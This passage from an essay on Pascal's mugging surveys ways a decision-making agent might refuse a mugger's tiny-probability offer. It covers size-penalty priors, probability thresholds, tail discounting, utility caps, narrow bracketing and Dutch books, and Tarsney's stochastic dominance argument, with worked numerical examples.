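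The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should adjust estimates in this way but denied that a normal distribution (bell curve), or the related log-normal one, suited Pascal's mugging. He did not say why, but one reason might be that a normal distribution makes extreme results almost impossible. It gives an action only about 1 chance in 10<sup>23</sup> of having a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean, and everyday experience can hardly justify such confidence about rare events. A distribution that made extreme results more likely would reduce large claims less.

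### Choosing a prior for what it rules out

Some defenders of a size penalty build it into the agent's prior instead of deriving it from experience or from a count of people. On this prior, the probability of having great influence falls in proportion to the size of the influence, and infinite influence has probability zero. Philosophers call such a prior dogmatic, usually as a criticism. An agent with this prior can still think a sensible long shot worthwhile, such as voting when it has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election that affects a million people. But it will not be moved by someone who says only that it can't rule out an enormous reward.

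The obvious objection is that this is wishful thinking, because the agent chooses its beliefs to avoid the consequences of the alternatives, when it should decide what is likely before deciding what to do. Defenders reply that learning from experience has no better justification. If we start by assuming that every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next toss from 99 heads in a row. To learn anything, we have to assume that simple patterns are more likely, and justifying that assumption from experience would be circular.

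The comparison gives the dogmatic prior only modest support. An agent can't learn without favouring some patterns over others, but it can refuse a mugger without this prior, for example by limiting how much it values any reward. Usefulness is also a weak guide to choosing a prior, since an agent could favour simplicity everywhere except in one pet theory and still learn nearly everything. And if the agent gives infinite influence a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise that probability.

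One reply is that a probability only describes how an agent is prepared to bet, so an agent can assign zero to something as a policy without finding it inconceivable. Yudkowsky, however, says in *Pascal's Muggle* that his penalties affect what an agent believes as well as what it does, and he looks for a kind of world in which they would be accurate. The best he can find is a speculative multiverse in which simpler universes have a larger share of reality and each universe divides its share among everything in it.

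An agent that adopts a dogmatic prior to protect itself from muggers has a practical reason to apply it to the running total, because a mugger could otherwise get around the prior by splitting a large promise into small ones.

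## Ignoring small probabilities or capping large values

An agent can also refuse the mugger without changing what it believes about him. It might treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, or limit how much any reward can be worth to it. Both ideas are older than Pascal's mugging, and both have trouble with a mugger who splits his offer into smaller ones.

### The case for a threshold

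A threshold rule treats every probability below some fixed level as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends such a rule because agents who maximise expected utility will sometimes, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, retells one of Monton's examples. You have 1,000 days to live, and you can stake some of them on a coin that someone will toss until it lands heads, up to 999 times. If the first head comes on toss *n*, you win 2<sup>*n*</sup> days. You have a half chance of 2 days, a quarter chance of 4, and so on, so each possible toss adds one day to the expected value, which comes to 999. But if you stake close to 999 days, there is a 7 in 8 chance you will have fewer than ten left.

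Without the limit on tosses, this is the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that players should ignore the very unlikely results. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports the thresholds later writers chose. Buffon, the eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Monton ignores anything as unlikely as 50 tails in a row, which is about one in a quadrillion, but thinks each person may choose their own threshold. With Monton's own threshold, Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet, since he thinks the mugger has only a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise.

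Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests making it less arbitrary by considering how many deals of the same kind a person could make in a lifetime. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10<sup>100</sup> happy lives, and you give him a 1-in-10<sup>21</sup> chance of doing it. If you accepted one such deal every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion of them. The chance that none ever paid off would be 99.9999999998%, so you would almost certainly never see the average that the expected value represents. But this argument counts a lifetime of deals together, so it gives no reason to apply the threshold to each deal separately.

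*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* describes another possible basis for refusing the mugger. Suppose reason requires an agent to prefer one option to another only if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total utility. An agent that is very unsure how much utility the world will contain regardless of its choice may then be free to pass up a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, even if taking that chance has higher expected utility. That permission is enough to justify refusing.

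Defenders of ignoring small probabilities can also cite Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, which argues that an agent that never ignores them would value any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty. Since the agent can't be completely sure that infinite rewards are impossible, it would have to spend its life looking for actions that make one very slightly more likely.

### Many small risks

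In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen tests the threshold rule with a game. Your friend treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero, and you offer to roll a twenty-sided die with him. On 1 to 19 you pay him a penny, and on 20 he pays you more money than he has. He agrees, because he ignores the chance of ruin and expects a free penny. He would refuse to commit to two rolls at once, because the chance of at least one 20 is 9.75%. But he will accept the same two rolls if you offer them one at a time, and after 14 rolls he has probably lost everything. A lower threshold would not save him, because you could use a die with more sides.

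Almost any continuing danger can be divided like this. If a disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in the next century and the risk is constant, it has about a 1-in-5.2-billion chance of happening in any given minute. An agent whose threshold lies between those two figures will take precautions when it thinks about the century but not when it thinks about the minute. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the everyday example of looking both ways before crossing a road. The chance that this will save your life on any one crossing is tiny, but you would be foolish to give up the habit.

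The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same point about nuclear power in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He grants that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But suppose that nuclear engineers ignored every chance of that size, and that each component in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, they would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

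A threshold can also make an agent turn down a series of offers that it should accept. In one of Barrington's examples, you live with a fire chief who sleeps at home on one randomly chosen night a year. A friend offers you $1 billion if the chief is at home tonight, in return for a penny if he isn't. The chance that he is at home is 1 in 365, so you refuse if you ignore chances below 1 in 350. Now suppose that on the first of January your friend offers you a separate bet like this on every night of the year. You would refuse each one, although together they cost at most $3.65 and are certain to win you $1 billion.

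The effect of splitting the mugging depends on whether the promises all rest on a single fact. If the mugger will keep all 2,000 promises or none, and the chance that he is honest is below the threshold, the agent refuses both the single $20 demand and each one-penny demand. Splitting then gains the mugger nothing unless the agent also has a size penalty, which might lift the smaller promises above the threshold. If each promise of $1,000 instead has its own separate 1-in-50,000 chance, an agent with Buffon's threshold still refuses every penny demand, even though the whole series gives it about a 4% chance of winning at least $1,000 for $20. The agent would accept the series as a single offer but refuse each part of it, which is the reverse of the inconsistency that Branwen found in agents with a faster penalty.

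Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, another defender of thresholds, reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Branwen's friend would then consider all the rolls he is likely to play, and the engineers would consider all their components. This joint evaluation would also deal with many other kinds of splitting.

The reply has to cover groups as well as individuals. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the earth unless someone stops it. Many teams could each try to stop it at a small sacrifice. Each team has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably succeed. If every team ignores its own tiny chance, nobody tries. So each team has to consider whether all of them together have a reasonable chance. Kosonen points out that this does not help the mugger. He either has magical powers or doesn't, and the chance that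 he does is the same however many people pay him.

That is a good answer to the objection that pooling would bring back the mugging. But the agent must still decide which choices are similar enough to pool, and the threshold rule doesn't specify how. Over a lifetime, even unrelated small risks can add up to a large one.

### Dividing the outcomes of a single gamble

An agent can run into the same trouble when it makes only one choice. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who must never kill civilians but may ignore any risk below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's missile would then hit a building with 100 people in it, so he cannot fire. Doris's missile would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. Each outcome has a 0.2% chance, so she ignores both and fires. By the same reasoning,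 she could fire a missile that had a 90% chance of going astray if it were equally likely to hit each of 400 buildings with different numbers of people inside.

One might lower the threshold when there are more possible outcomes, so that Doris's is half of Boris's. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray. He is permitted to fire it. Suppose he will also win one of 1,000 prizes if the test goes well. Each successful outcome then has a chance of about 0.1%, so unless the threshold drops below that, Morris will ignore everything that could happen. But if it drops that far, he can no longer ignore the disaster, and he is not permitted to fire the missile, merely because someone has offered him a prize for a safe test.

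Kosonen considers several more careful versions of the rule, all of which have a cost.

| What the agent ignores | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Every outcome with a probability below the threshold | It is indifferent between nothing and a free, tiny chance of $1 million |
| The same outcomes, except when it needs to break a tie | It can prefer a gamble that is sometimes worse and never better |
| Improbable states of the world, comparing two options at a time | It can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
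| Improbable states, comparing all the options at once | A third option can reverse its choice between the first two |
| Improbable states, comparing each option with doing nothing | It can prefer a gamble that is sometimes worse and never better |
| The most extreme outcomes, by their combined probability | Its view of a gamble can change when the gamble is part of a larger one |

The circular preferences in the third row come from dividing a probability. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any chance below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1. When the agent compares A with B, 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2% chance. The agent counts this chance, values A at $20, and prefers it to B. It prefers B to C because it ignores C's 1% chance of $1,000. But when it compares C with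 A, 1 and 2 become separate states with a 1% chance each, because C pays different amounts on them. The agent ignores both states and prefers C because C pays $1 on all the other numbers and A pays nothing.

Tail discounting, in the last row of the table, is the most promising repair. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Doris's two disasters sit next to each other at the bottom of the ranking. Their combined chance is 0.4%, and she can ignore only 0.3%, so she can no longer dismiss the risk by dividing it in two. Kosonen shows that tail discounting also avoids the circles and the dominated choices, where an agent chooses a gamble even though another is better whatever one's taste for risk.

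The drawback is that the agent can accept a terrible bet when it is part of a larger gamble. Suppose the agent ignores the worst 1% and the best 1% of outcomes. It would refuse a coin flip between winning $1 and losing $1 million. But if it had a gamble with a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, it would replace the "nothing" with that same coin flip, because the loss would then be the worst 1% of outcomes, which it ignores. It would do this however large the loss was. This violates independence, one of the principles from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility, and it lets a trader take money from the agent.

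Tail discounting doesn't solve the problem of successive gambles either. If Branwen's friend ignored the worst 5% of outcomes on each roll, he would ignore the chance of ruin every time and play until he lost. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including this one, either leads back to chasing tiny chances of enormous payoffs or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this dilemma.

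### Why the weights have to add up

The simpler rules fail for a general reason. Suppose an agent scores a gamble by multiplying the utility of the payoff in each state of the world by a weight *w*(*p*), which depends on the state's probability *p*, and adding the results. Expected utility uses *w*(*p*) = *p*, while a threshold rule makes *w*(*p*) zero when *p* is small.

Take two states with probabilities *p* and *q* and the same payoff, with utility *u*. If the agent lists them separately, they contribute *w*(*p*)*u* + *w*(*q*)*u* to the score. If it lists them as one state, they contribute *w*(*p* + *q*)*u*. Description invariance requires the same score either way, so whenever *u* isn't zero,

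*w*(*p* + *q*) = *w*(*p*) + *w*(*q*).

Suppose also that certainty has a weight of 1 and that a more probable state never has a lower weight than a less probable one. If we divide certainty into *n* equally likely states, their weights are equal and add up to 1, so *w*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*. Combining *m* of these states gives *w*(*m*/*n*) = *m*/*n*. Any other probability lies between fractions as close to it as we like, and its weight must lie between theirs. So *w*(*p*) = *p*, and expected utility is the only rule of this kind that satisfies description invariance. Kosonen's versions also scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the argument as long as some other outcome is left.

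An agent could avoid the proof by always combining states with equal payoffs before applying the weights. It would then give the same answer under every description, but it would have Doris's problem. Two states that each pay exactly $100 would count as one, but if one paid a cent more, they would be counted separately and both might drop below the threshold.

A better solution is to make the weights depend on how the outcomes rank. The agent scores a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and working upwards. At each step it adds the increase in utility, multiplied by a weight *g* for the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of nothing and two further states, each with a 25% chance of $10. If each dollar is one unit of utility, the step from nothing to $10 adds 10 × *g*(0.5), and the step between the two $10 states adds nothing. Combining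 those states therefore leaves the score unchanged, and adding a cent to one of them changes it by at most 0.01. Stochastic discounting, one of the versions Kosonen puts in the last row of the table, works this way, with *g* equal to zero below the threshold.

Such rules are rank-dependent and satisfy description invariance, but they can still violate aggregation invariance. Suppose *g* is zero for probabilities up to 5% and equal to the probability above that. Two independent tickets, each with a 5% chance of $100, are then worth nothing to the agent individually. Together they give a 9.75% chance of at least $100, so the agent would pay up to $9.75 for the pair.

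### The case for a cap

The agent could cap the value it places on large rewards instead of ignoring small chances. Branwen admits that this has some appeal, because a body can feel only so much pleasure in a finite life, and another $100,000 can hardly have mattered to Bill Gates when he had $90 billion.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a stronger argument. God visits you on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept, and he keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than 1 chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

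Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things. It can let you give up a certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a bigger one, or it can let you refuse some exchange over a tiny difference in probability, however much the devil offers. Otherwise it must deny that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. They find all three unpalatable. An agent that maximises expected value can refuse one of the exchanges only if there is a limit to how good extra years can be.

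A cap therefore lets the agent stop and still maximize expected utility. Kosonen notes that standard derivations of expected utility from axioms, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, already require bounded utilities. De Blanc recommended a bound because an agent without one may be unable to calculate its expected utilities.

### A cap on each offer, or on the total

Branwen considers an agent with a cap of 20 billion. His formula counts any promise above the cap as zero, which would make 21 billion worse than 20 billion. It is more sensible to count such a promise as 20 billion, and the agent still refuses. Branwen's original mugging offers a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 100 quadrillion for a price of 20, and the cap cuts the expected return from 100 to 0.00002.

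Now let the mugger divide the offer into 5 million equal parts.

| | Whole offer | Each of 5 million small offers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 0.000004 |
| Promised reward | 100 quadrillion | 20 billion |
| Reward after the cap | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Expected return | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Decision | refuse | accept |

If the agent applies the cap to each offer separately, each part seems worth five times its price, and the agent pays the full 20. The division works because a cap sets a minimum acceptable probability, which is lower when the price is lower. An agent that can gain at most 20 billion should never pay 20 for less than a one-in-a-billion chance, but it may pay 0.000004 for any chance better than 1 in 5 quadrillion.

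A cap on the lifetime total stops this. Suppose the agent starts from zero and the mugger will keep either all his promises or none. Once the agent has paid for the first 20 billion, it will reach its limit if the mugger is honest, so the second promise is worth nothing. The agent refuses it and loses only 0.000004. However the mugger sets his prices and divides the sum, he can't collect more than 0.00002, the value to the agent of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of reaching its limit.

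If each of the 5 million promises had an independent one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being kept, the agent would pay for them all even with a lifetime cap. The chance that the mugger keeps at least one would be about 1 in 200 million, and that chance of 20 billion is worth 100. The split offer would be a much better gamble than the whole one, so the agent would not be inconsistent in accepting it.

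### Branwen's objections to any cap

Branwen thinks a cap would have unacceptable consequences. He imagines an immortal agent that can value only 20 billion units of pleasure. After a million years or so it reaches the limit, every action becomes equally worthless, and it sits still until it starves. He doesn't believe he would ever stop enjoying things and wait for death.

This objection applies only to a cap that the agent can reach. If the agent's utility instead approached the limit without reaching it, another happy day would always add something, and the agent would never have a reason to stop. But it would become extremely cautious. If it were certain of a life worth 99.9% of the maximum, it would refuse any gamble with a 0.2% chance of leaving it with nothing, even if the prize were a trillion times as many happy days.

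Branwen also asks how anyone could choose the limit. We might work out how much pleasure a person can feel in a century, but someone might later upgrade the agent to feel three times as much or live longer. If the limit is too high, the agent is open to muggings, and if it is too low, the agent gives up early.

A defender can answer that the limit depends on what risks the agent is willing to take, so we need not calculate it from facts about pleasure. Someone who would never give up 20 for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of anything, however wonderful, in effect has a limit of 20 billion. Most of us could give a rough figure like this, and could revise it if our capacities changed.

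That answer is less convincing when the agent cares about other people. Branwen imagines a rational Gandhi who wants to reduce the suffering of all mankind, whose numbers keep growing. It would be strange if relieving one person's pain became less important to Gandhi because he had already helped a billion others. The answer is even less convincing for threats. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people, so the agent needs a limit on how bad things can be, and beyond a certain point another billion deaths would hardly matter to it. Beckstead and Thomas are particularly sceptical of such a limit, since each additional year of a bad life seems as bad as the one before.

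They also object that on such theories, events far away in space and time can affect what we should do. If the cap applies to all the good in the world, the value of helping someone tomorrow depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live in other galaxies. Gandhi could avoid this by capping only the good he does himself over his lifetime. But then the mugger could go to 5 million people who share Gandhi's goal and ask each for 0.000004. Each would pay, because they would be well below their own limit, and the mugger would collect his 20.

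## Judging the total instead of the parts

In several of the defences so far, the mugger gained from splitting his offer only when the agent judged each piece as if it were the only one. Perhaps the problem is judging the pieces separately, and an agent that judged the total could keep a prior of almost any shape.

### Why dividing the sum makes no difference

Suppose that in each state of the world *s*, the offers an agent accepts pay *f*₁(*s*), *f*₂(*s*) and so on. The total payoff is

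*F*(*s*) = *f*₁(*s*) + *f*₂(*s*) + … + *f*ₙ(*s*).

Suppose also that the agent's rule for valuing these offers depends only on *F* and the probabilities of the states. If the mugger divides the same total differently, *F*(*s*) stays the same in every state, so the rule gives the same value.

The proof doesn't depend on what the rule does with *F*, so every rule of this kind satisfies description invariance. If all the mugger's promises depend on the same fact, an agent with capped utility values paying $20 at once the same as paying it in pennies. So does a very cautious agent that looks only at the worst outcome, which is a loss of $20 either way.

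The proof assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world. If the agent changes its probability that the mugger is honest whenever he divides a promise, it treats the two versions as different gambles. The proof also compares the whole offer only with accepting every part, but a split offer lets the agent stop partway. An agent that refuses the $20 demand might consistently pay 100 pennies and then stop, because the undivided offer never included the option of paying $1 for a promised $100,000.

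### How separate choices waste money

Judging offers separately can cost an agent money even without a mugger. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves this for nearly every attitude to risk. The proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus the sure sum the agent considers equally good. The premium is positive for a cautious agent and negative for one that enjoys risk.

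Suppose an agent values a 50/50 chance of $0 or $100 at $40. The expected value is $50, so the risk premium is $10. The agent also faces a 50/50 chance of losing $100 or nothing, which it values at −$45. The expected value is −$50, so the risk premium is −$5. The second gamble is the first with $100 subtracted from each payoff, and this lowers the risk premium by $15.

Someone now offers the agent $41 in place of the first gamble, and a sure loss of $46 in place of the second. Judging the offers separately, the agent takes the $41 and keeps the second gamble, which leaves it with an even chance of losing $59 or gaining $41. The reverse choices would have given it an even chance of losing $46 or gaining $54, so the possible loss would be $13 smaller and the possible gain $13 larger. The two gambles may depend on different coin tosses, so the reverse choices could still turn out worse on a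 particular day. But nobody who prefers more money to less would choose the first combination over the second.

Rabin and Weizsäcker's first proposition generalises the example. If adding a fixed sum to every payoff of some gamble changes an agent's risk premium by more than *δ*, then there is a pair of independent choices in which the agent, judging each separately, picks a combination that is worse by *δ* than another available one. In the example, prices of $40.01 and −$45.01 would have raised the loss from $13 to $14.98. Any change in the risk premium is enough, so the agent need not switch from avoiding risk to seeking it, as the one in the example does. The proposition covers any agent that prefers more money to less, can compare any two gambles, and has, for each gamble, a sure sum it considers equally good, even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility.

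Among agents that do maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion escape the trap. Their risk premium for a gamble stays the same when every payoff rises or falls by the same amount. One such agent is risk-neutral and values each gamble at its expected payoff. The cautious ones have a utility function of the form −*e*<sup>−*rx*</sup>, where *x* is the payoff and *r* measures the agent's caution. With *r* at 0.01 per dollar, a cautious agent values the first gamble at about $38 and the second at about −$62. The risk premium is about $12 both times, so no pair of prices can trap the agent.

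Judging partly by the total doesn't help much. Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider an agent that adds a score for its total result to a separate score for each choice taken alone. If its utility function is outside this family, it will pick a dominated combination in some cases, however little weight it gives to the separate scores.

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) work out exactly which agents, including those that don't maximise expected utility, can judge independent gambles separately without ever making a dominated choice. For any such agent, the sure sum it considers as good as a gamble must be a weighted average of the sums that agents with constant absolute risk aversion would consider equally good. The average may include the gamble's expected value and its best and worst payoffs.

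The same result applies to groups. Mu and colleagues imagine a bank where a trader chooses between futures contracts and an administrator chooses between insurance policies. The two can safely decide separately only if they have the same attitude to risk. Suppose the trader accepts $39 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100, while a less cautious colleague pays $49 for an identical gamble on another coin. The bank ends up with the same risk as before and $10 less.

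### When one fact settles every bet

These results are about independent gambles, but the mugger's 2,000 promises may all depend on whether he is a magician. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti to show that when gambles depend on the same facts, only risk-neutral agents can safely judge them separately. Any other agent will choose a dominated combination in some series of choices between correlated gambles.

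The restatement builds on *Dutch books* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2002). De Finetti imagined an opponent who could bet against any of a person's preferences. *Dutch books* removes the opponent and requires only that good decisions should still be good when taken together. It proves that an agent satisfies this requirement, along with some basic conditions on its preferences, exactly when it maximises expected value using a single set of probabilities.

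One of their examples involves a single coin toss. Suppose an agent prefers $9 to a ticket that pays $20 on heads, and also prefers $9 to a ticket that pays $20 on tails. If it judges each choice separately, it takes $9 twice and ends up with $18, although the two tickets together would have paid $20 for certain. Even an agent with constant absolute risk aversion can make this mistake, because it overlooks that each ticket pays when the other doesn't.

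Agents that like long shots have the opposite problem. A roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a $1 bet on the right one wins $35. A gambler who likes each of these bets and places all 37 wins $35 on one number, loses $36 on the others, and is certain to end up $1 poorer.

The theorem also helps locate the fault in an agent that applies a size penalty to each offer separately. The earlier agent's prior is 100 divided by the square of the promised reward. Suppose that one fact settles all the promises, and that the agent has paid 2,000 cents for 2,000 promises of $1,000. A bystander now offers it one cent for the right to collect the whole $2,000,000. The agent judges this as a single promise worth 0.005 cents, so it sells. It has lost $19.99 whether or not the mugger is honest. The agent used two different probabilities for the same fact, 1 in 10,000 when it bought and 1 in 40 billion when it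 sold, which it could not have done if it had judged all its dealings together.

Diecidue and Wakker also show that some agents that are not risk-neutral can safely judge gambles separately when the gambles never offset one another. Rank-dependent agents can do this if each extra dollar is worth the same to them and the weight they give to each event stays fixed. If one fact settles all the mugger's promises, they succeed or fail together, so they never offset one another. A rank-dependent agent with a threshold would then treat 2,000 pennies exactly as it treats $20, even though it undervalued two independent lottery tickets when it judged them one at a time.

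### What happens to the mugger

How well joint evaluation protects an agent with a size penalty depends on what the agent knows about the mugger's requests. If the mugger announces all 2,000, the agent with the inverse-square prior treats them as one claim that he will hand over $2,000,000. Each promise of $1,000 is then worth a tiny fraction of a cent, so the agent refuses to pay even the first penny. If the mugger says nothing about later requests, the agent can still apply its prior to the running total.

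| Request | Total promised so far | Chance that he keeps his word | Value of the newest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents |
| Second | $2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 cents |
| Third | $3,000 | 1 in 90,000 | 1.1 cents |
| Fourth | $4,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.6 cents |

The agent pays three cents and then stops.

Evaluating offers jointly doesn't protect an agent from a mugger who makes one enormous promise. If the agent's prior falls too slowly as the promises grow and its utility has no limit, the mugger can still succeed by promising more. Considering more choices together can even strengthen the case for maximizing expected value. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every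 time. This argument is convincing when good and bad luck should roughly balance over a lifetime, but much less so for muggings, because even a lifetime of such deals would almost certainly win nothing.

The agent could also count rewards that nobody has mentioned. Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that the agent can discount the mugger's offer if many similar rewards might follow from refusing him. For instance, other muggers may be waiting, and the agent can't pay them if it has given its wallet to the first. This lets the agent keep choosing by expected value, but the unmentioned rewards have to be about as likely and as large as the one on offer. A mugger who gives any evidence of his powers, or promises more, upsets that balance unless the agent has reason to think the other rewards grow too.

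### Planning for the next mugger

An agent can also decide how to treat muggers before meeting them. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue in which Pascal boasts of his bargain to his friend Arnauld. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is looking for people like him and urges him to make a plan.

Judging the total instead of the parts makes no difference if Pascal will judge tomorrow's evidence correctly, because his best plan is then to accept whatever looks good tomorrow. But Arnauld doubts that anyone can judge such small probabilities reliably, and the difference between 10<sup>−16</sup> and 10<sup>−19</sup> can turn a good deal into a bad one.

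They begin with a simple model. Half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and the other half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. Suppose each mugger offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 times the wallet if Pascal's guess were right. When Pascal guesses high, the offer is worth only about 0.75 wallets on average, so he should plan to refuse it. When he guesses low, the mugger has to promise far more, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets on average. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem less trustworthy, which he finds bizarre.

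Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees but replies that real people can judge trustworthiness a little, and that Pascal may also be wrong about how much to rely on his judgement.

In Arnauld's second model, Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. He still overestimates on average, because the average of 10<sup>−14</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−16</sup> is almost four times the middle value. Suppose the true probabilities follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, centred on 10<sup>−16</sup> with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup> by 225. He should then refuse an offer that seems worth 100 times the wallet, but accept one that seems worth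 1,000 times the wallet.

The figure of 225 appears to be a slip. Russell's figures follow if one uses the inverse of the variance instead of the variance. After Pascal makes this estimate, the most likely true probability is about 10<sup>−14.8</sup>, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 powers of ten. The average is much higher, about 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, because a few far more credible muggers raise it. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate. In this model, he should discount only estimates above about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, so planning for his own errors protects him less than Arnauld says.

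Russell's main conclusion still holds after correcting the arithmetic. The discount is always finite, so a large enough promise can overcome it. But a finite discount may still matter when nobody is adjusting the promise to defeat it. Arnauld's example is a donor who must choose between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project that might help far more people. If the donor tends to overestimate the project's tiny chance of success, reducing that estimate could change the decision.

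### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

The total that matters to an agent may include much more than its dealings with muggers. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers an agent that cares about all the value in the world but is unsure how much there will be, whichever option it chooses. Tarsney requires only that the agent avoid dominated options. An option is dominated if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

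A gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death doesn't, on its own, dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing carries no risk of a death. This can change when the agent is also uncertain about the rest of the world. For any level of total value, the gamble raises the total to that level if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives. It lowers the total below that level if it fails and the rest of the world is less than one life above that level. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the agent's probabilities are spread smoothly enough, the gamble improves the chance of reaching each level and therefore dominates doing nothing.

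The effect is strong for ordinary gambles and weaker for long shots. In Tarsney's illustration, an agent is 95% confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of zero. The agent can take a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of doing good.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success at which expected value favours it | Chance at which it dominates doing nothing |
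|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | about 0.3% |

In the first case the agent has to follow expected value almost exactly, but in the second it may refuse the gamble until the chance of success is twelve times higher than expected value requires.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently reports that enough background risk can make the gamble with the higher expected value dominant. This also applies to small bets, such as an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, which people often refuse. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) argues that, given plausible risks elsewhere in a person's life, no theory that takes those risks into account and forbids dominated choices can justify refusing such bets.

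Tarsney also proves a limit on what dominance can require. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. However large that number is, the agent may save the one life if the chance is smaller than roughly 1 divided by the spread of the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world, measured in lives. For a spread of a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a billion. The limit applies to the combined chance of all the good outcomes, so dividing one outcome into several, as happened with Doris's missile, does not avoid it.

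Dividing the mugger's demand does change what the agent must do, because the limit falls with the size of the demand. Suppose the agent gives the mugger a 1-in-10-billion chance of being honest. It may refuse to give up one life for his promise. But if he asks for something worth only a two-thousandth of a life, the limit drops to about 1 in 2 trillion, and the agent must agree if the promise is large enough. If it judged 2,000 such requests separately, it would have to grant them all.

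An agent that judges the offers jointly may stop after accepting the first. If the mugger is honest, keeping the first promise already raises the world far above any level of value the agent could otherwise expect. A second promise hardly improves the chance of reaching any ordinary level, while paying for it slightly reduces that chance.

This protection weakens as the agent becomes less certain about the rest of the world. Tarsney thinks the spread should be much wider than a billion lives, since nobody knows how large the universe is or how many beings live in it. A wider spread lowers the limit, so dominance could oblige the agent to accept gambles that closely resemble Pascal's mugging. Tarsney accepts this and would count it as having discovered a better argument for those gambles. That is a fair reply for someone who cares about the whole world, but it makes the agent's freedom to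 refuse depend on its views about distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas objected to the same kind of dependence in a cap on all the good in the world.

### Can anyone judge a lifetime of choices?

Nobody can foresee all the choices they will face, or compare every combination of them. Just 2,000 yes-or-no decisions allow about 10<sup>602</sup> combinations. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that if an agent's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are not too hard to compute, they look like the choices of someone who divides decisions into separate groups. It also shows that an agent with limited computing power can sometimes do better with shortcuts that would look irrational to an observer. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) suggests that people may judge choices separately for much the same reason, to keep their decisions simple.

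But an agent that has to divide its decisions into groups can still put all the mugger's requests in one group. They come from one man on the same terms, so only the number of acceptances matters, and the 10<sup>602</sup> combinations reduce to 2,001 possible totals. If he has announced the series, the agent doesn't need to predict later requests. Otherwise it needs only to remember what he has already promised, and in the earlier example, not knowing about the later requests costs it three cents.

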